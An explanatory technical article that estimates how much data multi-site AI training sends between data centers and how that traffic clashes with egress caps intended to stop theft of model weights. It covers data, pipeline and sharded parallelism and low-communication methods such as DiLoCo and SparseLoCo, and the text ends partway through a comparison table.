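# Training one AI model across several data centers: synchronization traffic and the security of model weights

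## What has to move between sites when one model is trained in several places?

Multi-site training means training a single AI model on chips in two or more data centers connected by network links. The main reason to do it is that the largest training runs may soon need more electric power than one location can easily supply. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* examines a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run spread over 23 sites, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity. According to the same analysis, Google has already split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several neighboring buildings.

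When several sites train the same model, they have to exchange very large amounts of data repeatedly throughout the run to keep the model consistent across them. This matters for security because one defence against theft of a finished model is to limit how much data can leave the building that holds it.

### One training step

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed set of calculations that use them. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Anyone who has all the weights can run the model.

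Training adjusts the model's weights in small steps, and Epoch AI's hypothetical run would take about 1.8 million of them. Each step uses a batch of training text that may contain tens of millions of tokens. In the forward pass, the batch goes through the model's layers in order, and each layer turns the previous layer's output into new intermediate results, called activations. The software then compares the model's predictions with the real text and computes an error. The backward pass runs from the last layer to the first and computes the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the error. Finally, an optimizer uses this gradient and earlier ones to adjust the weights, and the next step starts from the new weights.

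A model with 1 trillion weights, stored at 16 bits (2 bytes) each, takes up 2 terabytes (TB). The gradient has one number for every weight, so it is also 2 TB at the same precision. FSDP2, a current tool for distributed training in the PyTorch software library, can convert gradients to 32 bits before combining them, as *SS-HSDP* (2026) describes, which doubles the example gradient to 4 TB. The commonly used Adam optimizer keeps another 8 bytes of running averages per weight, or 8 TB in all, but these don't need to be sent between sites, because two sites that start in the same state and apply the same gradients will arrive at the same averages. A convenient unit for this traffic is the model copy, the size of the full set of weights at a stated precision, which is 2 TB for the example model at 16 bits.

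### Dividing the work between two sites

The simplest way to divide the work is data parallelism, in which each site has a complete replica of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The sites compute different gradients because their data differs, and if each applied only its own gradients, the replicas would diverge. The sites therefore average their gradients before any of them updates its weights. They do this with an all-reduce, an operation in which every participant contributes numbers and receives their sum or average.

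Suppose a model has three weights. Site A's share of the batch gives the gradient (0.4, −0.2, 0.1) and site B's gives (0.2, 0.0, −0.3). Both sites need the average, (0.3, −0.1, −0.1). Large systems usually compute and share this average in two stages. Here, site A is responsible for the first two weights and site B for the third.

1. B sends A its first two numbers, 0.2 and 0.0, and A sends B its third, 0.1. Each site averages the part it is responsible for. This stage is a reduce-scatter.
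2. A sends B the finished averages 0.3 and −0.1, and B sends A the finished −0.1. This stage is an all-gather.

Each site has now sent three numbers and received three, as many as if the two had swapped their gradients. Better routing cannot lower this count. A site that knows its own gradient and the average can work out the other site's gradient by subtraction, so it must have received all the information in that gradient. Unless the sites compress or round the numbers, each must send the other one whole gradient at every step. For the trillion-weight model, each site therefore sends 2 TB and receives 2 TB per step.

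With more sites, the usual arrangement is a ring, where each site exchanges data only with its two neighbours. In Epoch AI's design, the traffic between neighbouring sites at each step equals the size of the model, in both directions. In general, each of N sites sends 2(N − 1)/N copies of the gradient, which is one copy for two sites and about 1.9 for 23.

Pure data parallelism needs no communication during the forward pass, and the all-reduce for one layer can run while the backward pass is still computing others, according to *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*. This overlap hides the communication delay but doesn't reduce the amount of data sent.

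Pure data parallelism is limited in practice because every chip must hold the entire model. *How To Scale Your Model* puts the ceiling at roughly 9 billion weights for a chip with 96 gigabytes of memory. Larger models need sharding, in which each chip permanently keeps only a slice of the weights. The standard version is fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), and *PyTorch FSDP* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) describes its PyTorch implementation. Just before a group of layers runs, the chips gather the missing slices from one another, compute with the full weights, and discard the slices they do not own. They gather the same weights again for the backward pass. A reduce-scatter then leaves each chip with the averaged gradient for its own slice.

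If one such group spans two sites, the weights themselves cross the link. Suppose each site holds half of the 2 TB of weights and fetches the other half only once per pass. Each site then sends 1 TB of weights for the forward pass, 1 TB for the backward pass and 1 TB of gradients, for a total of 3 TB, compared with 2 TB for plain data parallelism. This matches Zhao and colleagues' figure for full sharding, which is 1.5 times the communication volume of ordinary replication.

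Hybrid sharding makes it unnecessary to gather weights over a long link. Each well-connected group of chips holds a complete copy of the weights, split among its chips, and only an all-reduce of gradients passes between groups. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) applies this scheme to "supernodes", closely wired clusters of chips, and gathers weights only within each one. Supernodes are much closer together than data centers, but the case for hybrid sharding should get stronger as the link gets slower. Epoch AI's plan also uses data parallelism between sites and adds other methods within them. Only one gradient then crosses the link in each direction per step, and every site has a full set of weights spread over its chips.

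Pipeline parallelism divides the model by depth. One site holds the early layers and the other holds the late ones, so neither has all the weights. The first site runs the batch through its layers and sends the activations to the second. The second site finishes the forward pass, starts the backward pass, and returns the gradients with respect to those activations. The first site needs these to compute the gradients for its own weights. The weights and their gradients don't have to move between the sites.

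How To Scale Your Model describes the communication between pipeline stages as minimal. That is fair inside a data center, but between sites it depends on the batch size. The traffic grows with the number of tokens in the batch and the width of the model (how many numbers represent each token between layers), not directly with the number of weights. If the width is 16,384 and each number takes 2 bytes, a batch of 16 million tokens produces about 0.5 TB of traffic in each direction. A batch of 63 million tokens, which Epoch AI gives as the largest used to train DeepSeek-V3, produces about 2 TB in each direction, as much as the gradient of the trillion-weight example.

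(A further method, tensor parallelism, splits individual matrix multiplications among chips. It requires an exchange in every layer that the computation has to wait for, so it belongs inside a building.)

### Why limiting outbound data protects the weights

A thief who copies the weights can run the model on other hardware, out of reach of the developer's monitoring and safeguards. Ordinary security measures are meant to keep intruders out or catch them early. An egress cap, which is an enforced limit on the data leaving a secured site, slows the theft even if an intruder is already inside. If only 100 GB can leave per day, copying out 2 TB takes at least 20 days, no matter how complete the break-in is.

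Limiting how much data can leave a data center can help protect model weights because they are enormous, while a model's legitimate output, mostly text, is small. Most other secrets are too small for such a limit to help. A stolen password, for example, fits in a single network packet. Ryan Greenblatt developed the idea in 2024 in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, although he expected the basic idea to be well known already. In his design, an inner data center holds the weights and generates the answers, and an outer one deals with users. Everything that leaves the inner center goes through a few closely watched cables, preferably ones physically incapable of carrying the weights out quickly.

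Whether a cap can be tight enough depends on how much text a model produces relative to its size. Greenblatt argued that a developer will rarely generate more than 10 or 100 times as many tokens with its best model as it used to train it, since beyond that point the money would be better spent on training a better one. Using the rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per weight, he thought the number of generated tokens might be in the same range as the number of weights. That is optimistic, because at the upper end of his estimate a model would generate 2,000 tokens per weight. Even if compression reached the tenth of a bit per token that he hoped for, the model's lifetime output would be as large as about a dozen copies of the model at 16 bits per weight. It helps that users' prompts never need to be sent out and that a model's intermediate reasoning can often stay inside. Greenblatt gave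 the scheme about a 25% chance of cheaply ensuring that nobody could extract the weights without defeating physical security, and about a 60% chance that restricting and compressing uploads would at least be a useful line of defence.

In May 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave its systems, among more than 100 security measures introduced with Claude Opus 4. The accompanying report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), labels the control experimental and presents it as a step towards keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, should that become necessary. The aim was to lower the limits over time until an attacker would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being noticed. By February 2026 Anthropic was listing egress controls first among ten notable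 protections for its "multi-terabyte model weights", while stating that its security program could not handle sophisticated insiders or nation-state attackers with novel techniques. The limits were still on the list that August, according to a commentary on the company's next risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), though Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without showing which six. The actual limits are not public.

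A cap on traffic can't be lower than what customers need, so compressing that traffic allows a lower cap. Following a suggestion by Greenblatt, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, measured how much model-written text can be compressed when a copy of a smaller language model runs on each side of the boundary. The smaller model predicts each next token, and the sender transmits only what is needed to correct the predictions. On a large set of real chatbot conversations, this reduced the text to 18% of its original size. Tuning the predictor to the conversation's topic reduced it to 9%. Asking the large model to restate its answers briefly, which changes the wording, reduced mathematics and coding answers to about 3%. Weights are generally harder to compress than text, though people are working on that too.

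The companion post, *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, converts the ratios into time. It assumes, as a rough guess, that a large provider sends out 1 TB of text per day and that a frontier model is also about 1 TB. With a cap on outgoing data just high enough to serve customers, stealing the model would take one day. Compressing the text raises this to 5 or 10 days, and rewriting it as well raises it to perhaps 20. These figures assume the worst case, in which the thief uses the entire allowance. One commenter objected that every customer request would then fail for a full day, which somebody would surely notice. A thief who wants to stay hidden has to use a small fraction of the allowance and take much longer, which gives defenders time to detect the theft and stop it.

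The strictest limit is a one-way link. NIST, the US standards institute, defines a data diode in its *Data Diode* glossary entry as a device that "allows data to travel only in one direction". The hardware is physically unable to send anything back to the network the data came from, according to NIST's *unidirectional gateway* entry. A diode that points into a site lets training data and software enter but caps egress at zero.

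### Where training and the cap collide

Greenblatt treats training as easier to secure than serving users. He suggested that a developer might train in a separate data center with "even more extreme upload restrictions" than the one used for serving, then physically carry the finished weights across. This makes good sense for a run at a single site, because data has to go in but hardly anything has to come out until the end.

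With a second site, training produces far more outbound traffic than customers do. Epoch AI's hypothetical run allows about 5 seconds per step, for a much larger model and cluster. Applied to the trillion-weight example, that pace gives some 17,000 steps per day and about 35,000 TB leaving each site daily, compared with the 1 TB of customer text estimated above. Ordinary all-reduce also needs data to flow both ways, so it cannot work across a one-way diode. Methods such as DiLoCo, in which sites train alone for many steps between exchanges, reduce the daily total, but a single uncompressed exchange is still about as large as the model. Under a cap of 1 TB per day, two sites using ordinary all-reduce would complete one training step every two days.

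## How much traffic do frontier runs send between sites?

If two sites train one model step by step, the link between them must be exempt from the kind of egress cap just described, or training nearly stops. The exemption must be large enough for the data a real run sends. Companies publish the capacity of their links more readily than the traffic on them, so outsiders usually have to estimate the traffic from the size of the model.

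### Why developers spread a run

The power available in one building is often the first limit on a cluster's size. A Meta data center building typically has power in the low tens of megawatts, according to Meta (2025). In late 2023 the company built two clusters of 24,000 H100 GPUs each, NVIDIA's main AI training chip at the time, and sized each cluster to use all the power in a building. To build a larger one, Meta emptied five production data centers and turned them into a single cluster of 129,000 GPUs. Prometheus, its next cluster, is planned for 1 gigawatt and spreads over several buildings, weatherproof tents and nearby colocation facilities.

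Meta's *10X Backbone* (2025) reports that the company's clusters have outgrown its existing campuses, even counting undeveloped and neighboring land. Meta now searches outward from a campus until it finds enough power, staying as close as it can because network delays slow training. It also plans to connect regions hundreds of kilometers apart, according to Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics*.

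The grid is a further obstacle. Epoch AI notes that US requests to connect 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months to process. Utilities also hesitate to build lines and plants for one huge customer that might go bankrupt, and prefer smaller loads whose capacity they could resell. Microsoft put its second large AI site several states away from its first, and its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* similarly says that land and power made it necessary to spread the work.

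*Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Google, Cisco and Marvell were all working on networks to join such clusters across regions. A small site may not be part of a distributed run, however. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers as massive gigawatt projects lag* (Uko, 2026) reported that the two companies have been looking for facilities of 20 to 30 megawatts while they wait for their larger projects. Such sites can serve customers or run experiments without exchanging gradients with another site.

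Epoch AI expects developers to prefer one large campus wherever they can get it, because long links add points of failure and engineering work. It forecasts that they will prefer widely separated sites only above about 10 gigawatts. Training across neighboring buildings started at a far smaller scale.

### Meta's training across buildings

The most detailed account comes from Meta. Li, Golden and colleagues (2026) report in *ScaleAcross Explorer* that the company trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 GPUs in several. The buildings are fairly close together. Li and colleagues put the delay on the links between them near the bottom of a range that starts at 50 microseconds, the delay added by about 10 km of fiber.

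Each building contains several zones of tightly connected GPUs. Meta keeps tensor parallelism and other communication-heavy methods inside a zone, runs pipeline parallelism between zones, and uses data parallelism between buildings. Data parallelism is least affected by a slow link because nearly all of its communication overlaps with computation, and only one layer's share delays the training step. A pipeline stage can't start on a piece of work until the neighboring stage has sent it.

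Meta used fully sharded data parallelism, so both gradients and slices of the weights cross between buildings. Li and colleagues count one gathering of weights and one reduce-scatter of gradients per step. For the trillion-weight example with two sites, that means at least 1 TB of weights and 1 TB of gradients in each direction at every step. The link therefore carries the weights, which an egress cap is meant to hold back.

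Traffic between buildings made up 11.3% of all traffic on Meta's training network. Li and colleagues don't give the total, so we can't convert this share to terabytes. The links between buildings seem to have had spare capacity, since fewer than 0.01% of the packets that crossed them carried a congestion mark, compared with 0.05% of packets that stayed within a building.

The links out of a building have less bandwidth than the network inside it. At Meta, the ratio ranges from about 1:3 to 1:8, meaning one unit of bandwidth leads out of the building for every three to eight units inside. Suppose a building has 30,000 GPUs, each with a network connection of 400 gigabits per second, the speed in Meta's research cluster. Together they could send 12 petabits (12,000 terabits) per second. At a ratio of 1:8, the outgoing links could carry 1.5 petabits per second. The trillion-weight model is 2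 TB, or 16 terabits, so one full copy could leave the building in about 11 milliseconds.

#### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

To plan for longer distances, Meta built a testbed of separate GPU clusters joined by up to 500 km of fiber on spools. Engineers reduced the bandwidth of the connection by turning off links, and with 44 of 48 links off, the ratio was 1:16. One model ran on only 128 GPUs in the testbed and another on only 64 in a separate research cluster, and Meta used a network simulator to check the results at the scale of 100,000 GPUs.

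The experiments showed that the best method for the long link depends on the type of model. In a dense model, every token passes through every weight. A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, in each layer and sends each token through only a few of them.

Li and colleagues estimate that data-parallel traffic for a dense model is roughly 4H² + 3HF numbers per layer, where H is the width of the model and F is the width of the larger block inside the layer. This is the total for a layer before it is divided among chips. With E experts, each of inner width Fₑ, the second term becomes 3HFₑE. If H = 8,000 and Fₑ = 4,000, a layer with 16 experts has about 1.8 billion weights to synchronize, and a layer with 128 experts has 12.5 billion, seven times as many. Pipeline traffic doesn't change with the number of experts, because 8,000 numbers per token still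 go to the next stage.

The measurements are consistent with this. For a dense model of 17 billion weights, the two placements performed about equally up to a ratio of 1:4, and at 1:16 data parallelism between buildings was 28% faster. That advantage requires a large batch. With a small batch, fewer activations cross the link, so putting the pipeline between buildings is faster. For a mixture-of-experts model of 40 billion weights, with 128 experts and a ratio of 1:16, Li and colleagues report a 49% speedup from putting the pipeline between buildings. Earlier research from Microsoft and universities recommended the pipeline placement for distant sites in general, but that recommendation now looks too broad.

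This matters for security because a pipeline lets each site hold only part of the model. Developers are moving towards mixtures of experts, so on slow links a pipeline may be faster as well as keeping the full weights from collecting at any one site. But Meta, whose links had enough bandwidth, still chose data parallelism between buildings for the Llama 4 generation, even though the largest version, Behemoth, uses only 288 billion of its 2 trillion weights for each token.

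Slow links also favor hybrid sharding, in which only gradients pass between buildings. In the dense test at 1:16, it was about 7% faster than full sharding but used more memory per chip.

Distance between sites slows training mainly when the network loses packets. In Meta's simulations of a dense model, raising the delay from 50 microseconds to 1 millisecond lengthened each training step by 7% with data parallelism between buildings and by 10% with pipeline parallelism. When the network also lost 0.02% of packets, the same increase in delay lengthened steps by 30% and 93%, respectively. Li and colleagues found that packet loss between Meta's regions was more than 20 times as high as inside a building.

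Meta considered only "lossless" methods, which are mathematically equivalent to training on a single cluster, because it didn't want the network to interfere with tuning and debugging the model. This excludes DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind has run across four regions, though Li and colleagues intend to consider such methods once they are ready for production.

### What other companies have disclosed

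NVIDIA has tested step-by-step training over a much longer link. It trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion weights, on 3,072 GPUs in one data center, then on the same number split equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km apart. The split cluster ran at more than 96% of the single-site speed, even though a signal took 21 milliseconds to travel there and back.

NVIDIA used a hierarchical all-reduce, which works in three stages:

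1. The GPUs at each site add up their gradients among themselves, and each ends up with the site's total for one slice of the model.
2. GPUs responsible for the same slice at the two sites combine their totals over the long link.
3. Each site distributes the finished slices internally.

The software also split the exchange into chunks and sent them while the GPUs were computing. NVIDIA doesn't report the link's bandwidth, but at 16 bits per weight each site had to send at least 0.68 TB per step. The result is good evidence that distance alone doesn't rule out synchronizing at every step. It is weaker evidence about frontier runs, because the cluster was about a thirtieth the size of the one used to train Llama 4. A smaller cluster takes longer to process the same batch, which leaves more time for each exchange.

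Google has trained across sites since the first Gemini models. The computing specialist Glenn Lockwood quotes Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, as saying that Gemini was "trained across multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites". Each group of 4,096 of Google's own chips held one replica of the model, and Google used data parallelism across the groups. Epoch AI guesses from the likely amount of computation that the Gemini 2.5 run used two to four buildings.

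Microsoft has built a dedicated network, the AI WAN (wide area network), for training across data centers in different states. It connects sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that the largest training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of a single facility. The network has 120,000 miles of fiber, and Microsoft names OpenAI among its users. A Microsoft manager described "a network of sites supporting that one job". Lockwood quotes Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, putting the capacity at up to 400 terabits in 2025, presumably per second. These sources don't identify a model that Microsoft or OpenAI trained across the two sites, or how much traffic it produced.

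OpenAI has confirmed that it used several clusters to train GPT-4.5, according to Lockwood. Clusters can be in the same city or even on the same campus, so this doesn't show that the training spanned a long distance.

Analysts have claimed more than the companies have. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024), in *Multi-Datacenter Training*, wrote that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already carrying out plans to train across several campuses. They based the claim about Google partly on its construction of three sites about 15 miles apart around Omaha and Council Bluffs, and a fourth some 50 miles away in Lincoln. They expected these sites to form a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026. Building sites this close together makes joint training possible, but it doesn't show that any given run used all four. The claim about Anthropic also comes from the analysts, not the company. Epoch AI describes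 xAI as expanding a single site, the Colossus data center in Memphis, from 350 megawatts to a planned 1.5 gigawatts.

### How much bandwidth an exchange needs

For training that synchronizes at every step, a simple formula gives the bandwidth required in each direction:

bandwidth = (number of weights × bits per weight) ÷ (time allowed − delay)

The numerator, the data each link carries each way, is one gradient. This is exact for two sites without compression and nearly right for a large ring. With 23 sites, for example, each link carries 22/23 of a gradient each way. If the trillion-weight model's exchange must finish in a quarter of a second, the link needs about 64 terabits per second (Tbps), plus a little extra to make up for the delay. One pair of fibers in Meta's newest long-distance design carries 51.2 Tbps.

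Epoch AI's hypothetical 10-gigawatt run is a much harder case. Its 23 sites would house about 3.7 million GPUs, enough to train a model of 72 trillion weights on 2,000 trillion tokens in 100 days. The bandwidth it would need can be calculated in four steps.

1. **Batch size.** Larger batches mean fewer exchanges, but beyond a certain point, the critical batch size, adding more text to a batch hardly improves the gradient. Extrapolating from published experiments, Epoch AI puts this point at 1.1 billion tokens.
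2. **Time per step.** Dividing 2,000 trillion tokens into batches of that size gives 1.8 million steps, or one every 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI allows the exchange to add 5% to this, about 250 milliseconds.
3. **Delay.** Light takes 5 microseconds to travel 1 km of fiber, so a 4,800 km ring adds 24 milliseconds.
4. **Bandwidth.** At 16 bits per weight, the gradient is 1.15 petabits. Sending that in the remaining 226 milliseconds takes 5.1 Pbps.

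Epoch AI rounds up to 6 Pbps in each direction, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. At that speed the exchange takes about 220 milliseconds.

Longer routes have little effect on the bandwidth estimate. NVIDIA's round trip of 21 milliseconds was twice what a direct 1,000 km fiber would need, but doubling Epoch AI's delay raises the requirement only to 5.7 Pbps. Batch size has a much larger effect, and the figure used is extrapolated to 17 times the largest batch used for DeepSeek-V3. If the critical batch were a quarter as large, steps would come four times as often and the links would need about 30 Pbps. With batches the size of DeepSeek-V3's, 5% of a step would be about 14 milliseconds, which is less than the delay, so no amount of bandwidth would be enough.

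In another respect, the estimate is pessimistic. It assumes that the chips sit idle during the exchange, but Meta and NVIDIA both overlap communication with computation. If the exchange could be spread over the full 4.8 seconds, 0.24 Pbps would be enough. Perfect overlap is unrealistic because the last gradients aren't ready until the end of the step, but a real system could probably work with much less than 6 Pbps.

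#### What the network would cost

Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, with $290 million for laying 4,800 km of fiber (about 120 pairs in the trench) and $120 million for switches at the 23 sites. Building the data centers would cost around $90 billion, so the network would add less than 1%.

That is probably too low, because the itemized costs leave out optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light and back. At 800 gigabits per channel, each link needs 7,500 of them at each end, or 345,000 for the whole ring. If they cost $5,000 each, an assumed round figure, they would add $1.7 billion and bring the network to a little over 2% of construction costs. The network would still cost far less than the GPU racks, which Epoch AI estimates at $150 billion.

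Construction time may be a bigger problem than money. Epoch AI's sites are on average about 200 km apart along the ring, and Meta's engineers expect routes longer than 150 km to need amplifier stations. Epoch AI estimates that such equipment would cost under $5 million in total, but Meta treats the stations as substantial building projects with their own permits and lead times. Meta was glad that its first links were short enough not to need them.

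### What the links could carry

Links on this scale are no longer hypothetical. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) gives capacities of 16 to 48 Pbps between a pair of regions, several times what Epoch AI's plan calls for. WhiteFiber, a small cloud company, has joined two GPU clusters 52 miles apart with a 111.2 Tbps link, according to StorageReview's *WhiteFiber's Project Redwood Links Two H200 Clusters Into One 111.2 Tbps Supercluster*. At full speed, any of these networks could move the trillion-weight model in a fraction of a second.

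| Network | Capacity | Time to send a 2 TB model |
|---|---|---|
| WhiteFiber's two clusters (StorageReview) | 111.2 Tbps | 144 milliseconds |
| Microsoft's AI WAN in 2025 (Lockwood) | 400 Tbps | 40 milliseconds |
| One link in the hypothetical 10-gigawatt run (Epoch AI) | 6 Pbps | 2.7 milliseconds |
| A pair of regions (Meta) | 16–48 Pbps | 0.3–1 millisecond |

These figures are capacities, and actual traffic can be much lower. Epoch AI's 6 Pbps link would be busy for only about 0.2 of every 4.8 seconds, because it is sized for the short burst at the end of each step. Even so, it would carry 144 TB each way per step, or about 2.6 million TB per day. In the idle time between bursts, the link could carry more than 20 additional copies of the model.

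A developer could in principle cap the link at its average training traffic instead of its full capacity. For the trillion-weight model with a step every 5 seconds, the average is 3.2 Tbps in each direction. A cap at that rate would be well below the capacity of any network in the table, but a full model's worth of data could still leave the site every 5 seconds.

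## How do low-communication methods cut the traffic, and what do they cost?

The traffic is large because the sites synchronize at every training step. Low-communication methods let them synchronize less often, send fewer bits each time, or both. The best known is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023 and has since extended several times. Unlike the lossless methods that Meta preferred, DiLoCo changes the outcome of training, so it may make the model somewhat worse.

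### The DiLoCo algorithm

DiLoCo uses two optimizers. The inner optimizer, a variant of Adam, adjusts a site's weights at every step, as in ordinary training. The outer optimizer runs only when the sites synchronize. With M sites, one round goes as follows, as Douillard, Feng and colleagues described in *DiLoCo* (2023):

1. All sites start from the same shared weights, θ.
2. Each site takes H local steps on its own share of the training data. Site m ends up with its own weights, θₘ.
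3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the old ones. The result, Δₘ = θ − θₘ, is its outer gradient.
4. An all-reduce gives every site the average, Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / M.
5. The outer optimizer adds this average to a decaying total of earlier ones, the momentum: v ← βv + Δ. It then updates the shared weights: θ ← θ − α(Δ + βv).

The outer learning rate α sets the size of the update, and β sets how much of the earlier momentum remains. Only the averaging step sends data between sites.

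Suppose two sites are training a model with a single weight, currently 1.00. After H local steps, site A has moved the weight to 0.90 and site B has moved it to 0.96. Their outer gradients are 0.10 and 0.04, which average 0.07. The momentum starts at 0 and becomes 0.07. With α = 0.7 and β = 0.9, the values that Douillard and colleagues (2023) used, the update is 0.7 × (0.07 + 0.9 × 0.07) = 0.093. Both sites begin the next round from 0.907, whereas averaging their weights would have given 0.93.

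In the second round, suppose the outer gradients are 0.04 and 0.02. Their average is 0.03, the momentum becomes 0.9 × 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.093, and the update is 0.7 × (0.03 + 0.9 × 0.093) = 0.080. The shared weight falls to 0.827, which is lower than the value either site reached. Because the sites keep moving in the same direction, momentum carries the weight further that way. Plain averaging performed poorly in the DeepMind experiments, so momentum seems worth using, but it gives developers two more settings to tune.

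Each exchange is still as large as in ordinary data parallelism, so the saving comes from making fewer exchanges. With 500 steps between exchanges (H = 500) and 5 seconds per step, two sites training the trillion-weight model would synchronize every 42 minutes. Each would send about 69 TB per day instead of 35,000 TB.

The main experiment in 2023 used a partly trained model of 150 million weights and eight workers, each with text on different subjects. With H = 500, DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02 on held-out text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. Data parallelism with the same amount of data and computation reached 15.30. A single worker that made eight times as many ordinary updates used the same amount of computation and did better than both, at 14.72, but took eight times as long.

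### Lowering the peak

Synchronizing a hundredth as often can still require about a tenth of the bandwidth. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) simulated training a model with 405 billion weights and estimated the bandwidth needed to keep the chips computing 95% of the time. Data parallelism needed 324 gigabits per second (Gbps), and DiLoCo with H = 100 needed 34 Gbps. The reduction is less than a hundredfold because data parallelism can overlap most of each exchange with the backward pass, whereas basic DiLoCo sends everything in one burst while the chips wait.

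Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, made three changes to the method.

The first change was to divide the model into fragments of three layers each and synchronize them in turn. Each fragment still crosses the link once every H steps, so total traffic stays the same. But a 24-layer model has eight fragments, so sending them one at a time cuts peak traffic to an eighth.

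The second was to keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the averaged fragment arrives, the site blends it with the version it has trained in the meantime, for example by taking the midpoint. Delays of up to 10 steps raised the loss, or average prediction error on held-out text, by less than 0.2%.

The third was to round each number in the outer gradient to 4 bits, one for the sign and three for a power of two. The sites still add up the rounded numbers in 32-bit precision.

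To test all three changes together, the researchers trained a model of 1 billion weights at two sites with H = 100. After 250 billion tokens, its loss was 2.45, the same as with data parallelism. The sites exchanged 11 TB over the run, compared with 4,418 TB for data parallelism, a 400-fold reduction. Exchanging less often cut the traffic by a factor of 100, and using fewer bits for each number cut it by another factor of 4.

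The changes may depend on one another. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested the overlap without the fragments, using a 5-step delay on a model with 1.5 billion weights. Training diverged (the loss rose out of control) after about 900 steps with one group of settings and about 500 with another. Synchronizing one fragment at a time probably limits how much a late update can disturb the model.

### Letting sites run at different speeds

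Sites using these versions of DiLoCo still have to keep in step, so one slow or broken site can hold up all the others. Decoupled DiLoCo, released in April 2026, removes this requirement by dividing the chips into independent groups called learners (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo team, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*). A central synchronizer, which runs on ordinary processors, keeps the shared weights and runs the outer optimizer.

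1. After every step, each learner reports how many steps and tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment.
2. When a fragment is due, the synchronizer waits for reports from a minimum number of learners, the quorum. Most of the experiments used a quorum of one.
3. If there is time to spare, the synchronizer waits a little longer so that slower learners can take part. This extra time is the grace window.
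4. The synchronizer fetches the fragment from the learners that reported, averages their versions with more influence for learners that processed more text, and applies the outer optimizer.
5. It sends the new fragment to the learners, which replace their own version and keep training.

The team used 24 fragments and H = 24, so one fragment crosses at every step and the traffic is fairly steady. Learners send the synchronizer their weights rather than outer gradients, and the synchronizer always holds a complete model. The synchronizer has one part for each learner, and these parts combine outer gradients through an all-reduce. A learner that rejoins after a long failure adds traffic because it must copy another learner's weights and Adam running averages, which together are three times the size of the weights.

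In one test, eight learners on two types of chip trained a model of 2 billion weights. When the synchronizer waited for all eight, the chips did useful work 84% of the time, and the model averaged 54.4 on text benchmarks. A quorum of one kept the chips fully busy but lowered the average to 51.4. Adding the grace window raised it to 55.3 and still kept the chips fully busy.

### Sending only some of the values

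DiLoCo and its streaming versions eventually send a number for every weight. SparseLoCo, which Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, sends only the largest changes and saves the rest for later. Each site keeps a buffer e of changes it has not yet sent. At every synchronization, it does the following:

1. It shrinks the buffer slightly and adds the new outer gradient: e ← 0.95e + Δₘ.
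2. It picks the k largest entries, ignoring their signs, and rounds them to 2 bits each. This is the message s.
3. It sends s and subtracts it from the buffer: e ← e − s.

The sites then average their messages and subtract the result, times the outer learning rate, from the shared weights.

If the outer gradient is (0.50, −0.10, 0.05, 0.02) and the site can send only one value per exchange, it sends 0.50 and keeps (0, −0.10, 0.05, 0.02) in its buffer, ignoring rounding. If the next outer gradient also has −0.10 in the second position, the buffered value there reaches −0.195, which may now be large enough to send. Small changes are therefore sent eventually if they keep the same sign, but mostly cancel out if they alternate.

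Engineers call this technique error feedback. Douillard and colleagues (2025) had found that dropping values made the loss significantly worse. Sarfi and colleagues also got poor results when they added error feedback to ordinary DiLoCo. Error feedback worked once they also removed the outer momentum, apparently because the error-feedback buffer has much the same effect as that momentum.

One comparison of the methods used a model of 512 million weights, with eight sites and H = 15. Data parallelism ended with a loss of 2.69, DiLoCo with 2.76, and SparseLoCo with 2.70 when it sent about 3% of the values. Each SparseLoCo message was 17 megabytes (MB), compared with 512 MB for DiLoCo at 8 bits per value. Sending under 1% of the values reduced the message to 5 MB but raised the loss to 2.79.

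The largest published run with SparseLoCo trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, divided the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sent 64 values from each. Each value takes 2 bits plus 12 bits for its position, so a block takes 896 bits, or 0.22 bits per weight. They report more than 146-fold compression, which is correct relative to 32-bit numbers, but it is 73-fold relative to the 16-bit numbers used in the examples here.

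The table below shows roughly how much traffic the published settings would produce if two sites trained the trillion-weight model at 5 seconds per step. The figures for Decoupled DiLoCo are for a setup in which each site hosts its own part of the synchronizer.

| Method | Steps between exchanges of the same weights | Size of a full exchange | Sent by each site per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, 16 bits | 1 | 2 TB | 35,000 TB |
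| DiLoCo, 16 bits | 500 | 2 TB | 69 TB |
| Streaming DiLoCo, 4 bits | 100 | 0.5 TB, in fragments | 86 TB |
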